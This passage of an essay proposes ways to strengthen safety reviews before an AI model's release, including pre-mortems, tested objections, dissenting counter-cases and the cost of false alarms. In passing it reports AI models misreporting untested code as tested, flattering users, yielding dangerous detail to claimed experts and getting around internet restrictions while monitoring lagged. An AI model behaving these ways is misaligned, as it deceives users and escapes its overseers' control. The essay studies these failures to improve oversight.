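Several findings support this. Seeing a number pulls even experts' estimates towards it. In Koriat's study, volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy better after they wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups whose members had privately favoured different options did better than groups whose members had agreed. But all of those tasks had answers that somebody could look up or work out. For a claim about rare catastrophes, reviewers' estimates are more useful for showing where they disagree than for calculating the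 risk.

Suppose five reviewers give the claim about test difficulty 98%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 60%. One reviewer has a serious doubt, but the average of 88% makes it look like mild doubt shared by everyone. The chair should find out what she knows. Opening the meeting by reading out the verdicts would be a mistake, because a group that finds it agrees may never discuss the facts, like one of the groups choosing a pilot. The chair could ask for evidence first and reveal the numbers afterwards.

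At this stage, the decision-maker should also write down what she would need to see in order to release M, delay it or withhold it. Otherwise she can adjust the standard later to fit the result. The reasoning is the same as for fixing a test's pass mark in advance, but no experiment with release decisions directly supports this precaution.

### A pre-mortem while delay is still possible

Nine weeks before release, the team can still act on a pre-mortem by writing new tests, changing the monitoring and rerunning the tests. The cadets helped by a short pre-mortem could also change their plans right away. One week before release, an honest answer to "Why did M fail?" mostly creates a problem for the person who gives it.

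The best support for running a pre-mortem before an AI release is that pre-mortems produced better ideas than brainstorming among engineers examining a torpedo plan and auditors looking for possible fraud. Applying these results to AI models is extrapolation, and so is assuming that better ideas lead to a safer release.

The failure the leader asks people to imagine will affect what they think of. A chemical attack directs attention to malicious users. After the events of April 2025, a second scenario seems worth a few minutes: "Users gave M excellent ratings until the day we withdrew it. Why did we withdraw it?" This treats the failure as certain, as Klein recommends, and rules out the answer that the usual measurements would have given warning. Someone might write that M encouraged people to stop taking their medicine, or that it told programmers it had tested their code when it had not.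 Nobody has tested whether people find more problems with such a scenario than with the standard one.

Language models can then add objections that the team missed, once people have written their own.

### Objections with a test attached

The team logs each plausible reason, with an owner and a result that would confirm it. Precise objections are fairly easy to handle this way, but an experienced tester may have only an impression, as happened with the April 2025 update.

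Suppose one of M's testers writes, "It gives in too easily when you sound like an expert." The owner asks her for the conversations that gave her this impression. He then writes 40 requests, each in two versions, one from an anonymous user and one from a user who claims to be a professor of chemistry. If M gives dangerous detail to the professor more often, the tester was right, and the developer knows what to fix. If it doesn't, the developer has lost perhaps two days.

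This treatment will not work for some impressions. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for defeaters, the claim then counts as unsupported until somebody resolves the objection. At OpenAI in 2025, by contrast, vague unease had to outweigh good results to stop the launch. Applied strictly, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule would let any bad feeling block a release forever. To avoid that, the developer can give the owner a fixed time, say ten days, to devise a test. After that, the decision-maker either delays M or accepts the remaining risk under her own name.

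No experiment has shown that logging objections leads reviewers to find more real flaws. The argument for logging them is based on ordinary record-keeping and on past failures such as the Nimrod safety case.

### A counter-case from someone who disagrees

The reviewer who put the claim about test difficulty at 60% in her private estimate is the natural choice to write the counter-case, if she is willing. She needs several weeks, the test logs and the right to request new tests.

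In Nemeth's experiments and in the study of managers by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, sincere dissent worked better than an assigned advocate. The participants weren't reviewing a long technical document, and the dissenters didn't have weeks to investigate, so expecting a sincere author to do better here too is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

OpenAI's dissent comes from someone who did not write the safety case, but the published description does not require that person to have doubts. The company should be able to find someone who does. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of its employees signed a petition for pacing the development of frontier AI. Someone who wants the whole industry to slow down may still think a particular safety case is sound, so the company would have to ask about the case itself.

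If nobody at M's developer gives any claim a low probability, the company can look for a doubter elsewhere. If that fails, it appoints a devil's advocate, preferably a tester who has broken an earlier model, and gives her the same time and access a sincere critic would get. Greitemeyer's experiment suggests that a formal advocate can also be useful alongside real disagreement, at least when a group has already put effort into a failing plan. But the advocate should not replace the sincere critic.

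In OpenAI's procedure, the dissenter estimates the risk as well as listing objections, a practice worth copying. If the safety team estimates a 2% chance that a test will expose dangerous behaviour and the dissenter estimates 30%, the result is evidence of which of them understands the model better. After twenty or thirty such tests, the company would know whose estimates to trust. This is an inference from research on calibration, and the method works only for claims that somebody can check.

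### A written answer from the decision-maker

A week before the planned date, the person with authority to release M replies to the counter-case and each open objection. She records which objections she accepts, which she rejects and on what evidence, and which unresolved risks she is taking. The author of the counter-case can add a sentence on whether the reply addresses the argument.

In one of Kerschreiter's experiments, students requested more balanced reading when they expected to rebut objections than when they expected to justify their decision. Asking the decision-maker to reply with a memo headed "Reasons for releasing M" might therefore encourage the bias that the review is meant to correct. It would be better to tell her at the start that she will have to answer the strongest objections. Kerschreiter's later experiment suggests that even this may not help if she is already very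 confident.

Otherwise this step has little experimental support. OpenAI's guidelines require the training team to answer the dissent. This is useful because the team knows the technical details, but only a senior leader can explain why the company is going ahead despite an unresolved doubt.

### How the procedure can fail

Deadlines can make all five steps ineffective. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They write that the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and that the company added no security measures. The reporters saw the messages, but the employees are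 anonymous, and OpenAI may have had reasons that the emails don't show. On this account, nobody needed a technique for thinking of the objection, because two employees had already raised it with the right executives.

David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned, says the company "sprints from one launch to the next". The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* also reports the company's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both statements can be true, since a company can hurry in most months and stop after an accident. M's developer could announce a range of release dates and use the review to choose among them, because with a single date, every test that overruns leads to a dispute with the marketing department.

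Critics may also decide that speaking is too risky. In late 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped to lead its work on safety cases. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company maintains that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, but either way the episode could discourage a tester from writing the counter-case for M, particularly if she needs to consult someone outside the company. Before she begins, the developer should tell her in writing what she may share and with whom.

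Ritual use is harder to notice, because the documents look the same as those from serious use. In performance reviews, OpenAI holds the senior leader of a training run accountable for the run's safety case. This gives the leader a reason to want a sound argument, but it could also give them a reason to prefer a dissenter who finds only small faults. The developer of M can look for warning signs in its own records. If twenty counter-cases have led to no new tests, delays or changes to safeguards, either the models were remarkably safe or the developer has not been using the techniques seriously. It could find out which by submitting an old safety case with a known flaw, without telling the reviewers.

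A critic without access to the underlying evidence can do little more than restate general worries. If she can read M's safety case but not the test logs, for example, she can object that the tests might be too easy. With the logs, she can count how many tests lasted longer than one message.

Finally, the team may count a remedy before it has worked. Participants in the influenza trial regained confidence just by listing solutions. A remedy can also be less complete than it sounds. When an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions on 20 September 2026, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. A safety case could have correctly claimed that monitoring would detect such an event within 15 minutes, and a reader might easily have thought the danger would last 15 minutes. OpenAI's new guidelines call for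 an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. M's developer should rehearse such a pause, from the first alert to the final shutdown, before anyone becomes more confident because of it.

### The cost of false alarms

A review that stops bad releases will also delay good ones. In a hypothetical example, a company reviews 1,000 releases, of which 50 are seriously flawed. Reviewers catch 20 of the flawed releases (40%), miss the other 30, and delay 95 of the 950 sound ones (10%) by wrongly flagging them.

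Of the 115 releases that the review flags, only 17% are flawed. An engineer whose model is flagged will usually be right to think it is fine, and after a few false alarms she may stop taking the review seriously. A pass is not very reassuring either, because 30 of the 885 releases that pass are flawed, so passing lowers the chance of a flaw only from 5% to 3.4%.

The review may still be well worth having. Let H be the harm that the company avoids by stopping one flawed release, D the cost of one delay and R the cost of one review. Then

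net benefit = 20H − 115D − 1,000R

If a review costs a tenth as much as a delay, the benefit is positive whenever H is more than about 11 times D. For a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon, H could be thousands of times D, and the company should tolerate many more false alarms than this. For a small change to a chatbot's tone, the full procedure would probably cost more than it saved, and a private estimate with one contrary reason might be enough. It is difficult to know in advance which changes are small, and OpenAI wrongly expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle.

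Giving more people a veto catches more flaws but also blocks more sound releases. Suppose any of three leaders can veto a release, each has the error rates above, and they judge independently. They will then stop 78% of flawed releases (1 − 0.6³), but also 27% of sound ones (1 − 0.9³). Testing the objections works differently. Suppose a follow-up test clears 80% of the sound releases that a single review has flagged, and confirms the problem in 90% of the flawed ones.

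| Procedure | Flawed releases stopped | Flawed releases missed | Sound releases held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 20 | 30 | 95 |
| Three independent vetoes | 39 | 11 | 257 |
| One review, then a follow-up test | 18 | 32 | 19 |

With the follow-up test, about half of the releases that the company still holds back are flawed, up from about one in six. The test also lets two more flawed releases through, so it does not replace the search for objections. A company could combine three vetoes with follow-up tests and get much of the benefit of both. In practice the leaders would not judge independently, because they would all read the same safety case, and if they always agreed, three vetoes would achieve no more than one.

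Companies will find it hard to learn their real error rates. Public use may expose the flaws in a model that passes review, as it did within days for the sycophantic update, but a company gets no such evidence about a sound model it withholds. Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public. M's developer could learn something by continuing to test the models it holds back and recording how many of the objections that delayed them turned out to be wrong.

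How much a delay hurts a developer depends partly on its competitors. OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow its releases. It also argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's proposal. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a joint standards body for early 2027, as thezvi reported in September.

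If every developer had to pass the same check, a false alarm would harm each of them less, since rivals could less easily take advantage of the delay. Users who would have benefited from the model would still have to wait. The proposal would begin with a check on how well people can monitor a model, but it does not specify what the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.
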